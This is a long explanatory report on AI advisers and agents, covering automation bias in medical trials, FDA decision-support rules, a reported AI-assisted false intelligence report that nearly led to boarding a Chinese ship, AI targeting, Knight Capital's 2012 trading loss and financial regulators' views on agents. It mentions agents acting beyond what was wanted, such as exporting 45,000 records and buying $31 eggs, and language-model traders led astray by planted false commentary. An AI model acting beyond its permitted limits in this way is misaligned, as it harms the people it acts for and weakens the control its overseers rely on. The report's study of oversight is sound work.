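| At least one source supported it | 77% | 35% | 1.2 |
| All decisions | 64% | 65% | 1.8 |

When a source seemed to support CORA's answer, the doctors were hardly better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones than someone who accepts every answer. They still benefited from its advice because it was usually right. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a source about the right disease or drug can look like proof even when it lacks the fact needed to answer the question.

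The 35% comes from only 23 decisions, and the researchers didn't assign good and bad sources at random. Doctors who already doubted their own answer may have been more inclined to see support in a source. The study also had no group of doctors who reconsidered their answers without AI, so a second look may explain some of the improvement.

Rejecting AI advice does not by itself show good judgement. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians initially disagreed with an image-reading system in 499 of 1,300 assessments. They switched to its diagnosis in 79% of those cases and were then almost always right. When they rejected its diagnosis, their final answer was correct only 32% of the time. Professors rejected it more often than senior residents but were no more accurate when they did (11 of 26 correct, against 14 of 30).

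### Where AI advice improves care

The best evidence that AI advice helps doctors comes from tasks where the AI points to something for a doctor to check. MASAI, a Swedish trial summarised by Sánchez, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to breast screening with AI support or to the standard reading by two radiologists. The AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with standard reading, and had 44% less reading work. Cancers found between screening rounds, which can indicate that screening missed them, were slightly less common in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women, against 1.76). In a trial with 685 colonoscopy patients, doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 54.8% of patients when AI marked suspicious spots on the video, against 40.4% without it.

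Results for open-ended diagnosis are less consistent. Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Later trials were more favourable. According to *AI Consilium* (2026), doctors who used GPT-4 to plan patients' care scored higher than those who didn't, though they took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

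Sánchez suggests that the difference comes from how much effort checking takes. A radiologist can inspect a marked spot in seconds, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Yudkowsky raises the same problem on a larger scale in his objection to tool AI. Sánchez's explanation fits the results, although none of these trials tested it directly.

Neither the care-planning trial nor Everett's showed that a doctor with AI reliably does better than the AI alone. If the same were true on the wards, a doctor's review would add little accuracy and might reduce it. But in a written case the relevant facts have already been selected, whereas a doctor on the wards has to examine the patient and decide what to ask.

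In practice, people may also ignore an adviser that is usually right. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of 16 Kenyan clinics, found that clinicians ignored many useful recommendations. Interviews and surveys at the same clinics linked this to unhelpful answers that had made clinicians lose confidence in the system. In another trial in routine care, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, doctors' notes were similar whether or not the chatbot had assisted the consultation. This is some evidence that doctors weren't copying its assessments wholesale, but the trial can't show how many errors they would have caught, because there were no known errors in the advice.

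### Designs that raise the catch rate

Warnings about particular recommendations have the best support so far. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers planted serious errors in the advice for three of them. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, plus a score and a red, amber or green light for each recommendation. The scores and lights were based on ratings by three language models from different families. The group given this extra information scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

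The trial can't separate the effect of the lights from that of the accuracy figure. The lights may also work less well outside a trial, because the researchers planted the errors in one model's advice and the other three models were unlikely to repeat them. When a model makes a mistake that nobody planted, the others may make it too, which would produce a green light for wrong advice.

Explanations of AI advice have helped clinicians less than advocates hoped. *AI Consilium* cites a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when pictures showed them the basis for the advice.

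Having doctors commit to an answer before they see the advice is a sensible precaution, but its advantage is unproven. CORA's users answered first and still abandoned 17 of 48 correct answers when the advice was wrong. Everett and colleagues found that doctors did better with AI advice than with conventional resources, whether they answered before or after seeing it. Committing first also records what the doctor thought before the AI had any influence. With such records, a hospital could calculate how often its doctors catch the AI's mistakes once the true diagnoses were known. Without them, it can't distinguish a doctor who agreed with the AI from one who deferred to it.

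### Whether doctors lose the skill to check

Doctors may catch fewer of AI's mistakes over time if working with it leaves them out of practice. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after they introduced AI into routine use. Across 1,443 examinations by 19 doctors, the share in which the doctor found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. In comments published by The Hospitalist, the researchers noted that every doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

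The study was observational, with no random assignment of doctors or patients to AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall. Sánchez lists changes in the mix of patients, seasonal variation and existing trends as other possible explanations. The researchers were surprised that the decline was steeper at centres with higher starting rates. Chance could produce that pattern, because a centre with an unusually good quarter will tend to do worse in the next.

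A prospective Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI in colonoscopies. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after AI use, and measured how often an examination found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of examinations before AI use and 27.2% after. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% while using AI, but once it was removed they did no better or worse than at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients.

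The two results are compatible. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients during the second period, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so a loss of vigilance might be real but temporary. The experienced Norwegians had also gained nothing measurable from the AI, and perhaps never came to rely on it. The trial was too small to rule out a modest decline among them. The Polish situation is the relevant one for catching errors, because a doctor has to notice what the AI misses while still using it.

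### "Cognitive surrender" outside medicine

People other than doctors also defer to AI. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) add AI as a third system to the familiar division of thought into quick intuition and slow deliberation. This third system operates outside the brain and can support the other two or replace them. Shaw and Nave call deferring to AI when it is wrong "cognitive surrender".

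Wharton researchers ran three experiments with more than 1,300 participants and nearly 10,000 trials (Wharton Executive Education, 2026). Participants accepted wrong AI answers 80% of the time, according to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, so they caught about 20%. Wrong answers in an experiment harm no patients, so the figure may not apply on a hospital ward, although the 34% in the CORA study is not much better.

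The cause may have less to do with machines than the new term suggests. Sánchez describes an experiment that gave doctors the same incorrect advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy about equally under both labels.

### The American test for unregulated advice

US law makes the checkability of advice a condition for leaving software unregulated. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software, but a 2016 law exempts software that supports clinical decisions if it meets all four of these criteria:

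1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional, rather than to a patient.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that the professional is not meant to rely primarily on them.

The image criterion excludes the AI in the breast-screening and colonoscopy trials from the exemption. The law therefore regulates the kind of advice with the strongest evidence but can exempt written advice, which has weaker evidence.

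FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, issued on 29 January 2026, recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by describing the intended patients, the required inputs, how the software reaches its recommendations and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also flag missing or unexpected patient data. Software for urgent decisions fails this criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the recommendation. The guidance also discusses automation bias, including both following wrong advice and failing to act without a prompt.

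That version replaced one from 6 January, which the FDA had issued without asking for public comment. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call the lack of a comment period unusual for changes of this size, and quote the FDA's commissioner as wanting to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Under the current text, the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules for software that gives a single recommendation, such as one antibiotic, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the agency still hasn't explained which decisions count as time-critical.

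The trials support the FDA's concern about automation bias more strongly than its remedy of independent review. The doctors in Pakistan had training, reference books and about 12 minutes per case, but faulty advice still lowered their scores. CORA's users had to read and judge every source before deciding, which is close to an ideal independent review, yet a source that seemed supportive made them more likely to abandon a correct answer. Reviewing any single recommendation from the Epic alert would not have exposed its defect, although the validation results the FDA requests could help.

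Parts of the FDA's guidance resemble what worked. The accuracy figure in the traffic-light trial is a short version of the validation results the FDA wants from developers. But the lights showed how other models graded each recommendation, and the FDA does not ask for an outside check of that kind.

The CORA results suggest that written advice improves doctors' accuracy on average, so regulation might delay something useful. They also suggest that the benefit comes mainly from the software's accuracy, whereas the exemption depends on the doctor's ability to review its advice. Developers could measure that ability by planting errors and counting how many doctors catch them. The guidance says only that some developers may need to do usability testing, and it sets no minimum catch rate. Suppose the FDA accepted that heparin dosing on an ordinary ward was not urgent. The adviser's screen could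 then satisfy the fourth criterion by showing the guideline, the trial results and a recorded weight of 176 kilograms, even if no one had tested whether doctors notice that the weight is wrong.

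## Military advice from AI: the Chinese ship nearly boarded in 2026

The doctors in the trials knew which advice came from an AI system. In a large organisation, advice can pass through several people, and those who act on it may not know that AI produced it. CNN reported such a case on 18 September 2026. That spring, during its war with Iran, the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report that an analyst had written with a chatbot's help. The intelligence report was wrong, and officials stopped the operation shortly before it was due to begin.

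### What CNN's sources said

Lillis and Cohen (2026) write in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* that the intelligence report described the ship, then in the Middle East, as carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Their sources were anonymous, and not every source described every part of the episode. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reprints the passage that shows which sources described which parts.

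| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| The military planned to intercept the ship | Four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two of the four |
| Military aircraft were already in the air | One of those two, and another source |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |

Officials confirmed none of this. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, where the underlying intelligence originated, did not respond to CNN, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026). Central Command, which runs US forces in the Middle East, did not immediately respond either, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). Many outlets repeated the story, but they relied on CNN, so their reports are not independent evidence. CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying.

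The outlets also differ on whose mistake it was. The summary above the Straits Times article says the analyst misidentified the cargo, while the article itself says the chatbot did. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* says an analyst discovered the problem. That is probably a misreading of CNN's article, which says officials discovered it when they examined the analyst's report. According to CNN, the chatbot misidentified the cargo, and the analyst accepted its answer and passed it on. On that account, the chatbot was an adviser, and the analyst was the first person who could have rejected its advice.

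The claim about the cargo would not have seemed absurd. In late 2025, US special forces had boarded a ship in the Indian Ocean and seized Chinese-made components that officials believed were meant for Iran's missile programme, according to a Wall Street Journal report described in *"Entirely False" Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026).

### From a cargo list to aircraft in the air

Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, and Ynet give enough of CNN's account to reconstruct the sequence:

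1. An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's manifest, its list of cargo, into a chatbot.
2. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, meaning intercepted communications and other transmissions, and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI a second time, to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report.
4. The report circulated within the military, and planning for an interception began.
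5. Armed personnel prepared to board, and aircraft took off.
6. Officials looked more closely at the intelligence behind the report, discovered the error and called off the operation.

The analyst had the best chance of catching the error, at step 2. Anyone with the manifest can compare its wording with the chatbot's conclusion. But the chatbot had also drawn on other material, and checking how it had combined everything could have taken as long as doing the analysis by hand. Doctors face the same difficulty when they check a proposed diagnosis. It isn't clear why the chatbot went wrong. It might have misread a technical term, confused two ships or invented a connection, and each error would call for a different check.

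Another analyst or a supervisor could have reviewed the report before it circulated, though it isn't known whether anyone did. Afterwards, the planners could have asked whether any other source supported the claim about the cargo.

Step 3 made those later checks less likely. Ynet notes that military decision-makers are used to treating the standard format as a sign of a reliable source. When people wrote such reports themselves, the format was also modest evidence that someone had spent time on the analysis. A chatbot can produce the same format in seconds from a conclusion that nobody has examined, so readers can no longer infer much from it.

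The finished report probably alarmed more people than the chatbot's original answer would have if it had stayed in a chat window. Yet military leaders usually regard mundane work, such as putting findings into a template, as a safe use of AI. Melissa Johnson, the top acquisition official at Special Operations Command, said AI should be "reducing the cognitive workload on mundane tasks", according to the Washington Examiner's *Head of US Special Operations Command wary of AI use in military* (2026).

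A label saying that AI had identified the cargo would have been an easy remedy. The Pentagon's principles already require its AI systems to be traceable. But according to Schuler's account of CNN's reporting, different parts of the military use different systems and safety procedures, and they have no single standard for verifying what AI produces. CNN could not establish whether the analyst's chatbot was commercial or government-made. The difference may be small, since a former senior official told CNN, in a remark quoted by Brittiney V, that the government's internal tools "are mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

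### Why an adviser could do nearly as much harm as an agent

The chatbot had no connection to an aircraft or a boarding team. But if nobody had checked what the report was based on, armed Americans would have boarded a Chinese ship, so the worst outcome was the same as if an AI agent had given the order.

Several people in a row look like strong protection, but only if each of them can see the error. Suppose that four people handle the advice in turn, and that each catches 34% of errors, the rate for doctors using the skin-disease system CORA. If their checks are independent, the chance that an error gets past all four is

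(1 − 0.34)⁴ = 0.19

Suppose only the first person sees the chatbot's answer, and the other three see a polished report with nothing visibly wrong. If those three catch nothing, the chance that the mistake gets through rises to 66%, the same as with one reader. The 34% is weak evidence about intelligence analysts, but the calculation shows how three extra readers can add almost no protection, and why the officials at step 6 had to examine the underlying intelligence to find the mistake.

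The human steps still gave the military some time. People had to read the report, plan an operation, prepare a boarding team and launch aircraft, and until the boarding they could reverse all of it by ordering everyone home. An agent with permission to send orders could have eliminated the time people spent reading and planning, but not the flight time.

That protection may have weakened as the operation advanced. At the start, nothing would have happened unless someone decided to act on the report, which resembles level 5 on the automation scale that grew out of Sheridan and Verplank's work. Once the aircraft were in the air, the boarding would probably go ahead unless someone intervened, as at level 6. People had gone from having to approve the action to having to veto it, although no one had changed the software's role.

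CNN's sources described one error that officials caught, which isn't enough to show how often such checks succeed. Nobody has published a count of the false AI-assisted reports that officials missed, or of those that led to no action.

This kind of mistake can also happen without AI. In 1993 the United States claimed that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship spent weeks at sea under American surveillance before inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none of the chemicals. One of CNN's sources described the difference AI makes: "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster." Diplomats had weeks to argue about inspecting the *Yinhe*, whereas officials in 2026 discovered the error when aircraft were already in the air.

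### How AI-supported targeting works

The ship was a case of one analyst with a chatbot. The US military also uses AI to find and choose targets, most prominently in the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to pick out objects in drone video. In outline, people and software divide the work like this:

1. The software gathers satellite images, drone video, radar tracks and other intelligence on one map.
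2. It marks objects that resemble something of military interest, such as a missile launcher.
3. An analyst examines a marked object and decides whether to nominate it as a target.
4. The software proposes which available aircraft or weapon could strike it.
5. A commander, usually with legal advice and an estimate of civilian harm, approves or rejects the strike.
6. A crew carries it out, and analysts assess the result.

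Of the four functions that Parasuraman and colleagues separated, the software does much of the first two, acquiring and analysing information. It helps with the third, deciding, and leaves the fourth, carrying out the strike, to people. It is therefore an adviser. A targeting officer told Bloomberg in 2024 that Maven let him sign off as many as 80 targets an hour, against 30 without it, which cuts the average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. Some of the time is saved because data no longer has to be moved between separate programs, which does not reduce scrutiny, but 45 seconds still gives an officer little time to question a target.

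The US military worked this way on a much larger scale in the war with Iran. In the first 24 hours, software generated hundreds of strike coordinates and helped the US hit more than 1,000 targets, according to a Washington Post report cited by Air Force Times. Futurism's *Moral Hazard* cites a Wall Street Journal figure of more than 3,000 targets attacked with the help of intelligence gathered by Claude, Anthropic's AI model.

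A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If one person spent half an hour reviewing each target, a commander would need 500 hours of work a day, or about 21 people reviewing around the clock, to keep up with the software. The US military can easily find that many people. The pace of the strikes doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target, because planners had probably examined many of them before the war began.

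In late February, a US missile strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the Iranian town of Minab, the worst known error of the campaign. More time alone would not have prevented it. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports an estimated 120 children killed, while Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School* reports about 175 to 180 people killed. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and that humans approved the strike.

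The early findings point to bad data. A Defense Intelligence Agency database still listed the building as a military site, according to a CNN report that Particle.news summarises. According to a Los Angeles Times report that The Decoder summarises, investigators found two main failures: people missed a note from an intelligence analyst, and the military's computer systems did not share information. Albergotti reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026) that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans, not AI.

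That may well be right about where the error began, but it is less reassuring about the approval step, because a person who checks a proposed target against an outdated database will find that the two agree. Catching this error required a separate source, such as a recent satellite image or the analyst's note. In the cargo report, by contrast, AI introduced the error and people found it, but they also had to go back to the evidence.

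Analysts quoted by Futurism warn that commanders who are supposed to verify AI-generated targets independently may become too willing to accept them. The automation bias seen in the medical trials makes this concern reasonable, although those trials did not involve soldiers or combat. Defense One (2026) quotes a related warning that using language models can discourage experienced intelligence analysts from following the intuitions that help them spot rare exceptions. A school in a building that used to be a military site is one such exception.

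### The Pentagon's case for speed, and a commander's caution

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released an AI Acceleration Strategy in January 2026, months before the false report about the ship. It aims to give three million civilian and military personnel access to leading AI models, at every level of classification. The planned uses range from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", which covers the steps from finding a target to striking it. In April, Hegseth told a congressional hearing that AI would help US forces respond faster and that they needed to be better at this than any adversary. Other officials argue that the US might one day have to fight China and so must not fall behind.

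This argument is strongest where a delay can be fatal. A crew defending a ship against incoming missiles may have only seconds, and waiting for a second opinion could kill everyone on board. The argument is much weaker for a cargo ship. If someone had spent an hour checking what the ship was carrying, it would have moved about 28 kilometres at a typical speed of 15 knots, and the US could still have intercepted it unless it was about to reach a port.

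Admiral Frank Bradley, who leads Special Operations Command, was more cautious than Hegseth. He accepted that AI could determine which targets to hit, but said people must first be sure it would direct violence "only where we intend". The Washington Examiner reported the remarks on 1 June, more than three months before CNN revealed that an analyst in his command had written the false report.

Bradley's standard is sensible but hard to apply without measurements. One of CNN's sources said the military lacked real guidance on how having a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or attacks on friendly forces. Commanders could get some of these measurements by planting false reports in exercises and counting how many their staff catch, as researchers did with the doctors.

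### Where policy separates advice from action

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive requires designs that allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

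A weapon that attacks only targets selected by an operator counts as semi-autonomous and does not need that senior review. Its software may find, identify and rank possible targets, as long as the operator controls the selection. The directive therefore draws its main boundary between adviser and agent. But an operator who accepts 80 suggestions an hour without investigating them still counts as selecting targets, and will probably catch far fewer errors than one who investigates each suggestion. The analyst's chatbot was not part of a weapon, so a review of weapon designs would not have covered it.

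Anthropic tried to hold a similar boundary through its contract with the Pentagon. *AI on the battlefield* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the Pentagon cancelled the contract and turned to OpenAI after Anthropic refused to remove restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued. A restriction on weapons that act without people still allows AI to help people choose targets, as Claude reportedly did in Iran.

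International rules are at an earlier stage. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN meetings in Geneva since 2014 and have long disagreed over whether rules should be binding. Many countries want a treaty, the US has favoured nonbinding commitments, and Russia has opposed new binding rules.

In August 2023 the Pentagon announced Replicator, an initiative to field thousands of relatively cheap autonomous systems, including drones, within two years. If operators supervise many drones at once, they will have less time to examine each proposed target, and the Pentagon will have to decide how much human judgement is still "appropriate".

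## Automated trading: Knight Capital's losses in 2012

In the case of the Chinese ship, people had to plan and launch the operation themselves, which gave officials time to find the mistake. Knight Capital, a firm that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, had no such delay on 1 August 2012. One of its programs sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million. The program's job was only to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them out for execution. Because it was fast and had permission to trade, it could do this much damage even though it could not plan or use language.

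### A missed server and a missing counter

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructs the events. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings. Knight's trading program, SMARS, took a customer's "parent" order and sent out "child" orders to fill it. An old feature called Power Peg used a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of SMARS without retesting Power Peg, and so did not discover that the feature would now keep sending orders after the parent order was filled.

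The rest happened within a week:

1. From 27 July 2012, Knight installed new code on SMARS's eight servers to prepare for a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg.
2. A technician missed the eighth server. Knight did not require a second person to check the installation, and nobody noticed.
3. At about 8:01 on the morning of 1 August, an internal system began emailing staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these messages before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them as they came in.
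4. After the opening, orders that reached the eighth server activated Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for purchases and sales it had already completed.
5. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers also still held Power Peg, so new orders activated it there too.
6. About 45 minutes after the trouble began, Knight stopped sending the orders.

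By then SMARS had turned 212 small customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving more than 397 million shares. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted stock and owed about $3.15 billion of stock it had sold without owning.

When the program stopped, Knight still held the positions it had built up. It could get out of them only by trading in the opposite direction, after its own orders had moved many of the prices. In 37 of the stocks, the price had moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading. Knight's own shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days, according to the Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013). The rival firm Getco helped to rescue Knight and merged with it in 2013. Knight also paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under its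 market access rule.

### Why watching the screen was not enough

A loss of $460 million in 45 minutes is about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. This is only an average, because the final loss depended on the prices at which Knight later disposed of the shares. The SEC's penalty equals about 70 seconds of losses at that rate.

The SEC does not say how long staff took to find the cause, but they were still looking for it while the orders went out. Even if an excellent engineer had traced the fault to the eighth server in ten minutes, Knight would have lost about $100 million by then. Nor could a person have approved the trades individually, since spending one second on each of the 4 million would have taken 46 days without a break.

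Knight's senior staff noticed something was wrong when a monitoring system called PMON showed large positions building up as soon as the market opened. But PMON was designed to display trades only after they had happened, so it could not catch any beforehand. It also raised no automatic alerts, did not show each account's limits, and lagged when trading was heavy. The unwanted shares were collecting in an account that held positions from several sources, which made it hard to see where they came from.

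Staff also had no instructions on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. SMARS handled at least 1% of US share trading, so switching it off would have interrupted customers' orders. This gave anyone unsure of the cause a reason to hesitate, even though delay added heavily to Knight's losses.

People had a much better chance to prevent the losses before the market opened. The first email arrived 89 minutes before the opening, about twice as long as the incident itself lasted. The SEC also concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented it. Knight had not assigned anyone to review the emails or double-check the installation, although people had time to do both.

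### Limits that do not depend on understanding the program

The SEC's market access rule, adopted in 2010, already applied to Knight. It requires brokers to run automatic checks before orders reach the market. These checks must block orders that would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit. They must also block orders that exceed suitable limits on price or size, individually or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates.

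Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but it had not connected the limit to SMARS, the software that sent orders. SMARS accumulated $6.65 billion of positions in 45 minutes, or about $148 million a minute. At that average pace, it would have passed $2 million in less than a second. Knight eventually lost about 7% of the value of its positions, which on $2 million would have been about $140,000. A firm-wide cap would have to be far higher, but even a $100 million cap would have stopped SMARS after about 41 seconds, with a loss of roughly $7 million.

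The other controls would have differed greatly in how much they helped.

| Control | What it measures | Likely effect at Knight |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on each order | Price and number of shares | Small: the average trade was only about 100 shares |
| Comparison of incoming and outgoing orders | Number of shares requested and traded | Large: 212 orders had produced millions |
| Cap on total exposure | Value of positions and outstanding orders | Large, if connected to the order system |
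| Kill switch | Nothing if a person presses it; a preset trigger if automatic | Large, but only if used early |
| Market-wide trading halt | Fall in a share index | Probably none: Knight was buying about as much as it was selling |

A kill switch cuts a program off from the market or cancels its outstanding orders. EU rules require firms that trade by algorithm to have one. *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, concludes from the case that brokers need controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally. Market-wide halts protect against a general collapse. American exchanges now pause all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% or 13% below the previous day's close, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%.

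None of these controls requires information about why a program is trading, so a cap on exposure would work as well on a language model as on SMARS. The automatic checks do require actions that come in a standard form and can be added up. Share orders meet this requirement because each one specifies a stock, a quantity and whether to buy or sell.

Much of what agents do is harder to count than trades. A limit on the number of records per export could have stopped the account-reconciliation agent from sending out 45,000. But a $50 spending cap would have let Operator buy its $31 eggs, and a loan within a size cap may still be more than the borrower can afford. On the heparin ward, a maximum rate could block 3,168 units per hour for an 80-kilogram patient, but it would probably allow 1,600 for someone who needed 1,440. A kill switch can stop a wider range of actions, but only if someone can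 tell when to use it.

Intelligence could make these limits either more or less effective. SMARS could not notice that it had filled the 212 orders long ago, or find a way around a limit, but a more capable program might have done either. It might have evaded a limit by dividing one large order into many small ones, for instance, which is a reason to cap the total as well.

The rule alone did not make Knight safe. In its 2011 compliance review, Knight mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. That October, one of its trading desks mistakenly used leftover test data to generate prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not look more broadly at its protection against erroneous orders. In March 2012 its chief executive signed the annual certificate on the firm's controls.

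### What regulators say about agents that trade, pay or lend

Regulators' warnings about language-model agents in financial markets are mostly projections rather than accounts of actual losses like Knight's. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that point, as Commons reported in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*.

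The Bank has since become more concerned. According to Seers (2026), it maintained for years that existing rules were sufficient, until its deputy governor Sarah Breeden pointed to possible gaps in a June 2026 speech, *Agents of change* (2026). Breeden said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, and that shoppers mostly used agents for recommendations and paid for things themselves. She expected both to change and thought it unrealistic to have a person involved in every action an agent takes. Knight's 4 million trades support that view for fast trading, but they are weak evidence against having a person approve a mortgage.

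In October 2026 the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) published a survey that covered firms' use of AI agents. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that 80% of the firms that answered the full survey used agents to support decisions that people controlled. Some 46% had agents that could act within defined restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. These percentages are shares of firms, so they don't show how much money the agents control. In November the Financial Policy Committee judged that the use of agents in systemically important functions was still limited.

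The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for human approval, according to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). That seems more practical than requiring approval for every action. A trigger based on payment size is easy to automate, but one that catches unsuitable investments is much harder to write. The board's slides on its *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) present the proposals as a reference for firms, not an international standard.

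British regulators have concentrated on who is responsible when AI agents handle payments and loans. The FCA is mainly concerned with agents that move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions at speed and scale (Albu, 2026, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*). Regulated firms and their senior managers remain responsible for compliance, even if they bought the AI from someone else. Technology companies may need authorisation if their agents give financial advice or arrange credit. Firms also have to consider whether to accept payments ordered by a customer's agent, and how to establish what the customer allowed the agent to do. The Financial Policy Committee still regards liability and compensation for agents' transactions as unresolved.

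### Many agents making the same trade

The committee also warned that agents could destabilise markets even if each one worked as intended. A cap on one firm's exposure would have been enough at Knight, but it would not prevent this wider problem because it covers only that firm's trades. If 200 firms each have a limit of $50 million and their agents all sell $40 million of the same shares, together they sell $8 billion without any firm exceeding its limit.

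Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, examined how alike such agents might be. They separated each agent's trades into a part that responded to the gap between the price and the asset's true value, and a remainder. If the remainders are independent, they largely cancel out when many agents trade. If they are correlated, some of the variation never cancels. With *N* agents, an average correlation of *ρ* and a variance of *σ*² for each agent's remainder, the variance of the average remainder is

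*ρσ*² + (1 − *ρ*)*σ*²/*N*

The second term shrinks as more agents join, but the first stays the same. Across seven language models and 64 scenarios, the variance was 0.021 for a single model, and adding more models could not reduce it below about 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. The formula gives a variance of 0.0101 for 100 agents, compared with 0.0002 if they were independent.

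More capable models had more similar remainders, and sharing a developer made no clear difference. Firms may therefore gain less than they expect by buying from different developers, and agents built on the same model would presumably be even more alike. But the link with capability is less certain than it looks, because the comparison covered only 21 pairs of models, all drawn from the same seven.

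Acting alike sometimes helped. In a simulated market with one asset, prices followed the true value more closely as language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. The researchers then gave every agent the same commentary, with the false claim that the official estimate of the asset's value was 25–30% too high. When all the traders were language models, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times the baseline. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, traded in the right direction only 42% of the time, compared with 100% when the commentary was neutral.

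The test was harsh because the commentary instructed the agents to trade on the lower estimate and the market had no well-informed human traders to push the price back. The result shows that a shared falsehood can make helpful agents harmful, but not how often this would happen on a real exchange.

Other experiments are more reassuring about herding, where traders copy one another. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated classic investment experiments with language models and found that the models relied more on their own information than people did. The models did herd in some settings when explicitly told to maximise profit. The two studies are compatible, since agents that never copy each other can still make the same trade after reading the same news.

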